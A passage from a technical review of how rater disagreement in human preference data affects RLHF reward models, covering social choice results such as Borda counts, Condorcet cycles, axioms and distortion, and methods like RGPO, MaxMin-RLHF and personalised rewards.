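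Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. If the two dimensions were equally common, each person saw about seven prompts testing each one. The main analysis leaves out choices of a language model's default answer, which people in the United States picked 61% of the time, so a typical American has roughly three choices left per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even people with identical values would look quite different. How often people picked the default answer also varied between countries, from 61% in the United States to 35% in India, so national differences may exist outside the two dimensions, although translation could explain part of this gap.

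Raters' disagreements about values appear only when the answers they compare express different values, so a dataset of similar answers can hide disagreements that would matter once the system is in use. When models generated sets of four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters.

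Personal taste is a third explanation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 scored answers from PRISM and found that people differed consistently in what they rewarded, especially length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their scores. Participants' general statements about their priorities, such as how much they valued factual answers, did not predict how much weight they gave length.

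Information about a person improved the prediction of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved it by 1.11. This doesn't prove that tastes are nearly identical, because participants had a median of six conversations, too few to estimate their tastes well. Some of the variation between their scores also comes from self-contradiction of the kind Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues show that personal differences can be stable and still be of little use for prediction when each person provides so little data.

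### Difficult items and unclear instructions

People with the same values can disagree because an item is ambiguous or the instructions are vague. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by giving the same instructions to 13 language models and to the three researchers who wrote the paper. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their agreement (alpha) averaged 0.61. The models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, apart from one older model. In the other seven, the researchers' average fell to 0.28 and the models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

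The models and the researchers had difficulty with the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched one researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, and 66% when they did not. The 165 crowdworkers who labelled selected texts also disagreed more on those that had divided the researchers. However, they agreed with the researchers less often than the models did, which suggests that some of their errors came from inattention.

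This pattern points to ambiguity in the texts or instructions, since mistakes peculiar to one kind of rater would not fall on the same items. Shared mistakes are still possible, because language models learn from human writing and may misjudge the same misleading passages. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one study with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, so much of their earlier disagreement had come from the wording of the task. Other raters might benefit less, because the researchers had written the new rules and had seen the texts before.

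How answers are presented can also change which one raters prefer. Broukhim and colleagues had one group read pairs of chatbot answers and another hear them read aloud. The two groups' average scores favoured the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Agreement improved when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner, so many of the disagreements came from pairs with close scores. Both groups gave higher scores to longer answers and to whichever answer came second, but length had a stronger effect on readers.

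### Why one label per item is not enough

A divided vote, such as the earlier split of 73 to 27, can occur because raters have different stable preferences or because each rater's choice varies from one occasion to the next. When each item gets only one vote, the split can also come from differences between the items. For example, if the longer answer wins in 70 of 100 pairs, every rater may prefer the longer answer in those 70, where the detail is useful, and the shorter one in the other 30.

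Several raters per item would reveal this, but would not distinguish fixed differences from wavering. For that, at least some raters have to judge the item again. Let p be the probability that a particular rater chooses answer A, and suppose that repeated choices are independent. The chance that a rater repeats their choice is the average of p² + (1 − p)² over all raters. For two different raters, the chance of agreement depends only on the average of p. Subtracting one from the other gives:

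repeat rate − agreement between raters = 2 × Var(p)

The gap between how often raters repeat their own choices and how often they agree with one another depends on Var(p), the variance across people in the probability p of choosing A. The gap therefore measures how much their underlying preferences differ. If 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, raters agree with one another 58% of the time and repeat their own choices 100% of the time. If everyone chooses A with a probability of 70%, both rates are 58%, and the disagreement is entirely noise.

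Even a stable difference may come from something other than values, such as a consistent misreading of the instructions. Other evidence can help to separate the causes:

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous item | Many kinds of rater disagree on this item, and individuals change their own answers |
| Unclear instructions | Agreement rises when the instructions become more specific |
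| Error | Raters converge on a correct answer after checking facts or running code |
| Different values or tastes | Individuals repeat their answers, show the same leaning on related items, and still disagree after the task is clear |

None of these tests is conclusive on its own. For example, more specific instructions can also raise agreement by telling raters to ignore their values.

Most preference data does not allow such tests. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues, Anthropic's public dataset and PRISM each have one rater per prompt. Community Alignment has at least ten raters on 2,582 of its prompts, and its raters made a median of 67 comparisons each, enough to check whether a rater's leanings persist across items. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had several raters per prompt, but their public releases originally included only combined labels.

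### Stricter guidelines and rater screening

Stricter guidelines are most useful when a judgment has a right answer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), language models tagged each pair of answers by how objective and how controversial the preference was, and wrote a guideline for judging the pair. Human annotators verified part of the data, correcting the tags and guidelines before giving a final judgment. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. Language models then labelled many more pairs, guided by the verified examples.

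One of the resulting reward models predicted 70.6% of choices on a benchmark of real human preferences, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models in the comparison. On a benchmark of objectively correct answers, the score rose from 64.4% to 75.1%. Careful labelling can therefore improve predictions of both what people choose and what is correct, although the amount of data also contributed. But we cannot tell from accuracy on pooled choices whether the model served some groups better than others.

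When raters judge subjective preferences, a strict guideline can replace their own preferences with a rule. If raters must always choose the shorter of two adequate answers, they will agree almost perfectly, but the developer won't learn who wanted more detail. Nakamura and colleagues similarly warn that telling coders to mark every unclear text as "no" raises agreement but may produce labels that no longer measure what the researchers wanted to know.

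Selecting raters for agreement can hide real differences in preference. Suppose 60% of people always prefer concise answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. Two random raters agree 52% of the time. If a researcher who likes concise answers hires only raters who share that preference, agreement rises to 100%, although nobody has become more careful or changed their mind. Removing contested items has a similar effect. The main public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out items with high disagreement, which makes the labels look more reliable but removes many of the cases where users might want different answers.

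Developers can screen out careless raters, whatever their tastes, by testing them on items with an indisputable answer. Broukhim and colleagues showed each participant one sensible response and one that was clearly nonsense, and excluded the roughly one in nine who preferred the nonsense. Raters can pass this test whether they like long answers or short ones. But it catches only gross carelessness, and a rater who passes can still miss a subtle factual error. Harder items would catch more of these errors, provided the developer has verified the answers rather than just using the ones most raters gave.

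## Mathematical results on combining different people's judgments

Even if every rater is careful and consistent, a developer who trains one policy for everyone has to combine many people's preferences into one reward. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has studied this problem since the eighteenth century, and researchers have recently applied it to RLHF. Most of the results assume idealised raters and unlimited data, so the problems they identify cannot be solved by collecting more feedback of the same kind. The results do not show how often these problems occur in practice.

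### A large group and a group with stronger preferences

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 3 units of reward, and the other 40% prefer B by 6 units. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the majority picks A 95.3% of the time and someone in the minority picks it 0.2% of the time. When a developer pools the comparisons, A's share is

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 0.573

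The fitted reward therefore ranks A higher, by ln(0.573/0.427), or about 0.29. But the average utility, meaning what an answer is worth to people on average, favours B:

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6

The minority's stronger preference hardly affects the vote, because doubling a person's preference from 3 to 6 units only raises their chance of choosing the preferred answer from 95.3% to 99.8%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues do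 not treat average utility as a perfect goal either, because they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

In a uniform population where everyone prefers A by 0.29, A also wins 57.3% of comparisons. If each comparison comes from an anonymous person, the two populations produce the same data, however many comparisons the developer collects. Average utility is higher for B in the mixed population and for A in the uniform one, so any method that uses only these comparisons must get one of them wrong.

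*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that with at least two answers and two types of people, nobody can learn the ranking of answers by average utility without information about the raters (Proposition 5.1). The result holds for any continuous rule linking preferences to choices, so replacing the Bradley–Terry model with another such rule does not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for people who always choose the answer they prefer.

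Repeated judgments by the same rater remove part of the ambiguity. Raters would repeat their choice between A and B 94% of the time in the mixed population and 51% in the uniform one. Some newer training methods use links between a rater's judgments.

Measuring how strongly each group feels is harder, because a larger reward gap and a higher reliability, β, can have the same effect on a person's choices. If the 40% preferred B by only 3 units but had β = 2, they would make the same choices as before, but average utility would be 0.6 higher for A. Even with rater identities, a conclusion about average utility depends on assuming that the two groups are about equally reliable.

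### Ranking answers by their average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to people's pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance that people prefer an answer to one drawn at random from those under comparison. With more than two answers, this ranking doesn't always match the majority's preferences. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

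Adding a third answer, C, to the example shows the effect. The values in the table keep the original gaps between A and B. In the Borda count, an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win.

| Answer | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 56% |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 63% |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 31% |

A still wins 57% of its comparisons with B and 62% of those with C. But B wins 95% of its comparisons with C, because both groups prefer B, so the fitted reward now ranks B first even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Comparisons with C supply some of the missing information about how strong people's preferences are, since they show that the 40% prefer even C to A.

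The fitted reward agrees with average utility here only because C appears often enough. If C makes up less than about 18% of the answers the developer samples for comparison, A again gets the highest fitted reward. More data would not remove this dependence, because the sampling shares help determine what the fit estimates.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pew Research Center surveys. They treated each question's possible replies as competing answers and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party valued each reply. In 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), changing how often each reply appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and in 136 of those it could change the top reply. For half of the 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The results suggest that the effect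 does not require carefully chosen numbers, although they were calculated from estimated preferences and used survey replies such as "very likely" rather than chatbot answers.

The Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when individual deviations from an answer's average utility have the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers. Independent random errors can meet this condition, but differences in values usually don't, because someone who likes one answer for its politics will probably dislike an answer with the opposite politics. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two rankings can differ even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair of answers.

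Under a Borda count, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the developer samples all three answers equally and the 60% pretend to prefer C to B by swapping the two answers' values. B's Borda count falls from 63% to 44%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins because its count stays at 56%. Repeating items would not expose these raters, because they could give the same false answer every time.

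### Majorities that form a cycle

Raters can each have consistent preferences and still produce majority preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose one rater ranks X over Y over Z, another ranks Y over Z over X, and a third ranks Z over X over Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A score that followed these majorities would have to put X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which is impossible. Social choice theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle.

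Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, express the same point in terms of reward gaps. A two-to-one vote corresponds to a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the gaps from X to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X should sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But the gaps between scores around any cycle always sum to zero. In this symmetrical case, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

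Dong and colleagues also argue that richer internal descriptions of the answers can make this problem worse. A reward model that can't distinguish X from Z cannot represent people's preference for Z over X, while a more detailed one captures the whole cycle but cannot fit it. However, a richer description that keeps all the old distinctions can always reproduce the old scores, so its best fit cannot be worse if data is unlimited and nothing restricts how the model turns descriptions into scores. Any overall loss from added detail must come from limited data or other restrictions on training.

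In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no vote is tied, some reward can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that if at least three raters each rank n answers in random order, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it quickly approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

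This result is less damaging than it sounds, because it requires only one cycle anywhere among the answers. With three raters and three answers, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or 5.6%. Thirty answers contain 4,060 groups of three, so random rankings would produce about 226 cycles on average, but more than 94% of the groups would have none. Raters who mostly agree would produce fewer cycles. A cycle among poor answers also matters little if the policy will never give those answers.

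For training, it matters more whether one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote. Liu and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, the probability that such an answer exists approaches zero as the number of answers, n, grows. With three raters, it falls roughly as 1/√n.

### Training against a rival policy

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, instead of giving each answer a single score. It then looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat in more than half of comparisons. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In the symmetrical cycle, the equilibrium policy gives X, Y and Z each a third of the time. A policy that always gave X would lose to one that always gave Z.

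Liu and colleagues prove that if no votes are tied, the equilibrium consists of a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other by a majority. Otherwise, the equilibrium mixes several answers, which they see as a way to preserve minority preferences without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

The protection is limited. In the example with A, B and C, answer A beats both rivals, so Nash learning always gives A and the 40% never get B. When the policy mixes answers, it chooses among them at random, without matching them to the people who want them. In the cycle, each person gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite equally often.

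### When the reward overrules everyone

Social choice theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking, the rewards reproduce it whenever the reward model can.

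The Borda count violates majority consistency in the example with A, B and C. The majority preferences rank the answers A, B, C, but with equal sampling the fitted reward puts B first. The Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality when the reward model can give each answer any score. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward is linear, meaning that it is a sum of the answer's features multiplied by fixed weights. The last step of a typical reward model is linear in this sense, using features computed by a language model.

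This example adapts their construction to four answers. Length and clarity are measured relative to answer R. For 80% of raters, an answer is worth its length plus three times its clarity. The other 20% care only about brevity. Every rater compares every pair of answers and always picks the one that is worth more to them.

| Answer | Length | Clarity | Worth to the 80% | Worth to the 20% | Fitted reward |
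|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.70 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 1.18 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers S to R because S is slightly clearer and shorter. But the best-fitting weights, about 0.52 for length and 0.65 for clarity, give S a lower score than R.

The raters disagree about the other five pairs, which keeps the weights from growing, since a large gap in either direction would fit one group's votes very badly. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare this effect to a limited budget in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Comparisons between very different answers have the most influence on how that budget is used. S and R are so similar that ranking them wrongly gives an error of 0.703 on that pair, only slightly more than the 0.693 for a tie.

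Ge and colleagues show that other standard ways of measuring the error have the same problem, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking. They also construct a voting rule that satisfies both axioms, but their guarantee requires each rater's ranking to be one that a linear reward could produce.

A more flexible reward model does not guarantee Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network of any fixed width with limits on its weights. Three voters and two features are enough for this failure. However, their counterexamples grow with the model. For a polynomial of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. No fixed model size therefore guarantees Pareto optimality for all datasets, but a sufficiently large model could still fit any particular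 dataset of this kind.

Hollender and Kraiczy also find a condition under which linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality. Roughly, the comparisons must cover every direction of difference between answers equally, and the distance between the two answers must be the same in every pair. Majority consistency can fail even then. Real datasets do not meet this condition, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations by choosing which pairs to compare.

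Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimous preferences are rare when there are many raters. They consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If one answer is both more helpful and less harmful than another, a reward that ranks it lower would be hard to defend.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured violations in real rankings. In their dataset, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The researchers fitted linear rewards to 500 topics at a time.

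| Linear reward | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Fit designed to respect the axioms | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The ordinary fit rarely went against a preference that everyone shared, but it often went against the majority's. Most of these reversals were avoidable, since another linear reward with the same features made far fewer. However, the test used the same preferences as the fit, and with 768 features for 2,000 statements, a linear reward has a lot of freedom to fit them. The results therefore don't show how well either reward would match people's preferences about new answers.

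### How much average utility can be lost

Violating an axiom may harm people a lot or hardly at all. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm by a method's distortion. This is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the population where that ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility the best policy would have given them.

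Their analysis puts each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and uses β for how reliably people choose. The values in the example with A, B and C run from 0 to 6, which is equivalent to β = 6. Choosing A instead of B gives a ratio of 4.2/3.6, or about 1.17. This ratio depends on where the scale starts. Adding 6 to every value would lower it to 1.06 without changing anyone's choices.

If each rater makes one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

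D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of β by supposing that people pick their least preferred answer over their favourite 1% of the time. This gives β ≈ 4.6 and D ≈ 2.34.

The reason is the same lack of information as in the mixed and uniform populations. Suppose that β = 4.6 and that 10.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.05. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50. The special answer's average utility is 0.105, about 2.3 times the others' average of about 0.045. But the anonymous comparisons don't distinguish it from the others, so a method that guesses among many answers will almost always miss it.

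The next table gives the bounds for two methods. Gölz and colleagues represent the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a limit on how far the policy can move.

| Method | No limit on movement | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | D | D |

With β = 4.6, D² is about 5.5. Nash learning therefore has the best worst-case guarantee available from such data, but it can still do worse than another method in a particular case, as in the example, where it chose the answer with lower average utility.

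When the policy's movement is limited, RLHF does much worse if the answers people compare differ from those the policy can give. For example, suppose that on the 0–6 scale, 98% of people value answer H at 6, F at 1 and G at 0, while the other 2% value G at 6 and H and F at 0. H appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as F or G. G wins 2.2% of its comparisons with H, because of the 2% who favor it, while F wins 1.7%. Comparisons with H dominate the data, so the reward model ranks G above F, although people choose F over G 72% of the time.

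That mistake would be harmless if the policy could produce H. But if the starting policy almost never produces H and the limit keeps it from moving there, RLHF selects G, with an average utility of 0.12, over F, with 0.98. Nash learning avoids this because it compares F and G directly.

RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same kind of pooled fit and deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often. They do not show that its rankings are badly wrong. They also leave open how RLHF performs when the compared answers come from the starting policy, a setup that would remove the mismatch behind the example with F, G and H.

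### Which rule to use, and who chooses it

A defender of RLHF can reply that any single policy must compromise. If 60% of people want A, 40% want B, and the system cannot tell who is asking, no training method can satisfy everyone. Shirali and colleagues agree that a single policy is sometimes the right goal, for instance when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. In the defender's view, the mathematical results describe disagreement between people, and the practical question is which rule should settle it.

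The reply is right about the conflict between A and B, but it does not justify every result. When everyone prefers S to R, no compromise requires a reward to rank S below R. Disagreement also does not explain why the choice between A and B should depend on how often raters happen to see C.

Where people do disagree, the rules lead to different policies:

| Rule | Choice between A and B | Choice among A, B and C, sampled equally |
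|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (Borda count) | A | B |
| Nash learning | A | A |
| Highest average utility | B | B |

Shirali and colleagues favour average utility partly because people's choices reveal only differences in reward. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards should therefore not change which answer a rule chooses. They prove that among rules that combine people's rewards for each answer, only weighted sums meet this requirement. By contrast, a rule that protects the worst-off person would choose B with the values in the earlier table, where B is worth at least 3 to everyone, but would switch to A if every answer were worth 10 more to the 40%.

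This argument concerns what a developer can learn from comparisons, and it does not show that average utility is fair. Someone who cares most about the worst-off could collect other evidence about how well off people are. Average utility also has a practical problem, because anonymous comparisons do not determine it. A developer can, however, compute a Borda count or a Nash equilibrium from such comparisons.

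A result that looks like a defect under one rule can be a reasonable compromise under another. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value them at 0, 1 and 4, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. A model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons still ranks medium summaries first, because they win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but a medium summary is worth something to everyone, while a long or short one is worth nothing to two thirds of people.

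The right rule may also depend on the question. Ge and colleagues note that a maximum-likelihood fit such as Bradley–Terry suits raters who are all making noisy estimates of the same truth. That may be the case when raters judge whether a program works, but it isn't when they judge religious or political questions, where people can disagree without anyone making a mistake.

Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of rule as a social and policy question, and say a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. In practice, developers often make this choice through technical decisions about which raters to hire, which answers to compare and whether to record who gave each judgment. In the example, raising C's share of the sampled answers from 10% to 20% would switch the top-ranked answer from A to B, even though nobody had decided that the minority's stronger preference should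 count for more.

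## Tests of methods that model raters separately

Ordinary RLHF discards information such as who made each choice and how the votes on a pair split. Several research groups have built training methods that use this information. Some treat disagreement as error and estimate which raters are right. Others treat disagreement as a difference in taste and fit more than one reward function. A minority of raters that one method treats as unreliable can therefore get its own reward function under another.

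### Giving reliable raters more weight

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It assumes that every pair of answers has one true preference, which may be a tie, and works in four steps:

1. For each rater, estimate how often they vote for A, for B or for a tie when each of these is the true preference.
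2. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each true preference for every pair.
3. Update the rates with the new probabilities, and repeat until the estimates settle.
4. Drop the pairs whose true preference is most probably a tie, and train the policy on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

The version that worked best gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair a weight of 0.5, so contested pairs that remain after the fourth step still have considerable influence.

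Huang and colleagues trained policies on judgments from real raters, including those in MultiPref. With direct preference optimisation, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Simply dropping the pairs on which MultiPref's raters had reported the least confidence raised the Llama result to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's. RGPO also classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all raters counted equally, so part of its advantage may come from training on fewer contested pairs.

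RGPO needs a record of which judgments came from the same person. HelpSteer2 doesn't include one, so the researchers used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in, although judgments in the same position may come from different people. RGPO still improved most results. This does not prove that the stand-ins identified reliable raters, because dropping contested pairs could help even without knowing who rated them. Even in MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs.

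RGPO also cannot distinguish a careless rater from one with different tastes. If one rater makes random mistakes on 30% of pairs and another consistently wants something different from the majority on 30%, both look 70% reliable. The problem is worse for a rater who nearly always wants the opposite of the majority, because their votes count against their own preferences. If they vote for B on 90% of the pairs where the estimated truth is A, and on 10% of those where it is B, the second step treats their vote for B as evidence for A, at odds of nine to one.

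Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. But they report only overall win rates, which would not reveal whether a minority was worse off.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single model for all raters but have it predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version of their distributional preference learning, the model gives answer A a mean reward μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A. The probability that A beats B is then

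P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version spreads the probability over a fixed set of reward levels, so that an answer can have one peak among people who like it and another among people who don't. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. A developer can then score answers by a low percentile of the distribution instead of the mean, which penalises an answer that does well by one standard and badly by another.

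The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The data given to the model did not show which instruction applied to each pair. The researchers then gave the model jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer, and checked whether it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

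| Reward model trained on both kinds of comparison | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, scored by the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

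Both versions did worse than the standard model until the researchers scored answers by the low percentile, so predicting a spread did not help by itself. The choices came from real people, but the known difference between those people was in their instructions, not their values. The researchers tested only the reward model and did not train a policy on it.

Scoring answers by their 1st-percentile reward lets small groups veto them. If 98% of people value an answer highly and 2% strongly dislike it, the answer gets a low score. That may be sensible for instructions that could hurt someone, but it would also suppress useful information that a few people object to. The formula also treats the rewards for A and B as independent draws, so it cannot represent the fact that the people who like A are the same people who dislike B.

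*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) obtains a distribution more directly, from the probabilities a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 when it rates an answer to a prompt. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. An optional second stage uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to move ratings into the ranges 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3.

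With a 32-billion-parameter model, this objective beat the Bradley–Terry fit by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points on the benchmarks. The second stage cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. These are improvements in the reward model only. The 130,000 training samples came mainly from two public collections, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of them.

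The paper argues that a distribution with two peaks could represent disagreement between raters, but its experiments measure accuracy and calibration instead. They also score each answer by its average rating. An answer that half the raters give a 1 and half give a 9 gets a 5, the same as an answer that everyone rates 5, so any disagreement the model had captured would not affect the ranking.

### One reward for each group or person

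If raters fall into groups with different tastes, a developer can fit a reward model to each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a chosen number of reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats. It then trains one policy for everyone, improving it at each step for the group with the lowest average reward.

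In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated the raters, with instructions that gave two groups conflicting preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted every simulated rater into the correct group. The researchers trained policies from the model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Each cell below gives the win rate judged by the first group's preferences, then by the second's.

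| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, first group ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The last column shows that a single reward serves a small minority badly. But it exaggerates the benefit of the new method, because the paper describes fitting the separate rewards to groups of equal size. The gains over a single reward for equal groups range from under 1 point to 8. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the consistent direction of the gains is more convincing than any single gain.

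The algorithm also has to compare rewards between groups to find the worst-off group. A Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between scores within each group, so this comparison can depend on an arbitrary constant. *MPO* (2025) raises two more practical problems: balancing competing rewards makes training unstable, and fitting several reward models takes a lot of compute.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, adapt the reward to each user without sorting people into fixed groups. An encoder network turns a few of a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z, and a second network predicts the reward of an answer from the answer and z. The researchers train the two networks together, so z captures whatever helps predict that person's other choices. When a new user answers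 a few questions, the encoder infers their z, and a policy that takes z as an input adapts to them.

Poddar and colleagues ran into the same problem of scale when they trained policies. They replaced the raw reward with the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that a user would prefer an outcome to the alternatives. In simulated robot tasks, such as putting a bowl where a particular user wants it, the resulting policies succeeded more often than those trained on a single reward. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number a user had to answer.

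For language models, Poddar and colleagues tested only the reward model, again with simulated users. One user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other always preferred the more honest one. With GPT-2, the personal reward predicted 74.8% of choices and the single reward 49.8%. No single reward could have predicted more than half, because the two users were equally represented and the researchers had removed the pairs on which they agreed. With four users, who agreed on some pairs, the gap was smaller, at 61.5% against 53.5%.

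Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a method that needs several votes on each pair of responses but not the raters' identities. It looks for a small set of weighted reward functions that reproduces how raters split. If three raters in four prefer A to B, the reward functions that score A higher should have three quarters of the total weight. The error for a pair is the squared difference between the share of raters who prefer A and the share of weight on reward functions that do. A single reward function that ranks A first has an error of (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.06. The error is zero with two reward functions if the one that ranks A first has a weight of 0.75 and the one that ranks B first has a weight of 0.25.

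The algorithm adds one reward at a time. It fits the first to the observed vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, readjusting all the weights after each addition. The researchers tested it on four datasets, three of which contain votes from real people. Sets of two to four rewards had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six rewards.

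This comparison counts only which answer a reward ranks first. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward also predicts vote shares, and a reward gap of 1.1 between A and B would match a split of three to one. Halpern and colleagues count rankings because a trained policy mostly follows those rankings, but they trained no policies and show only that the rewards in a set rank sample answers differently.

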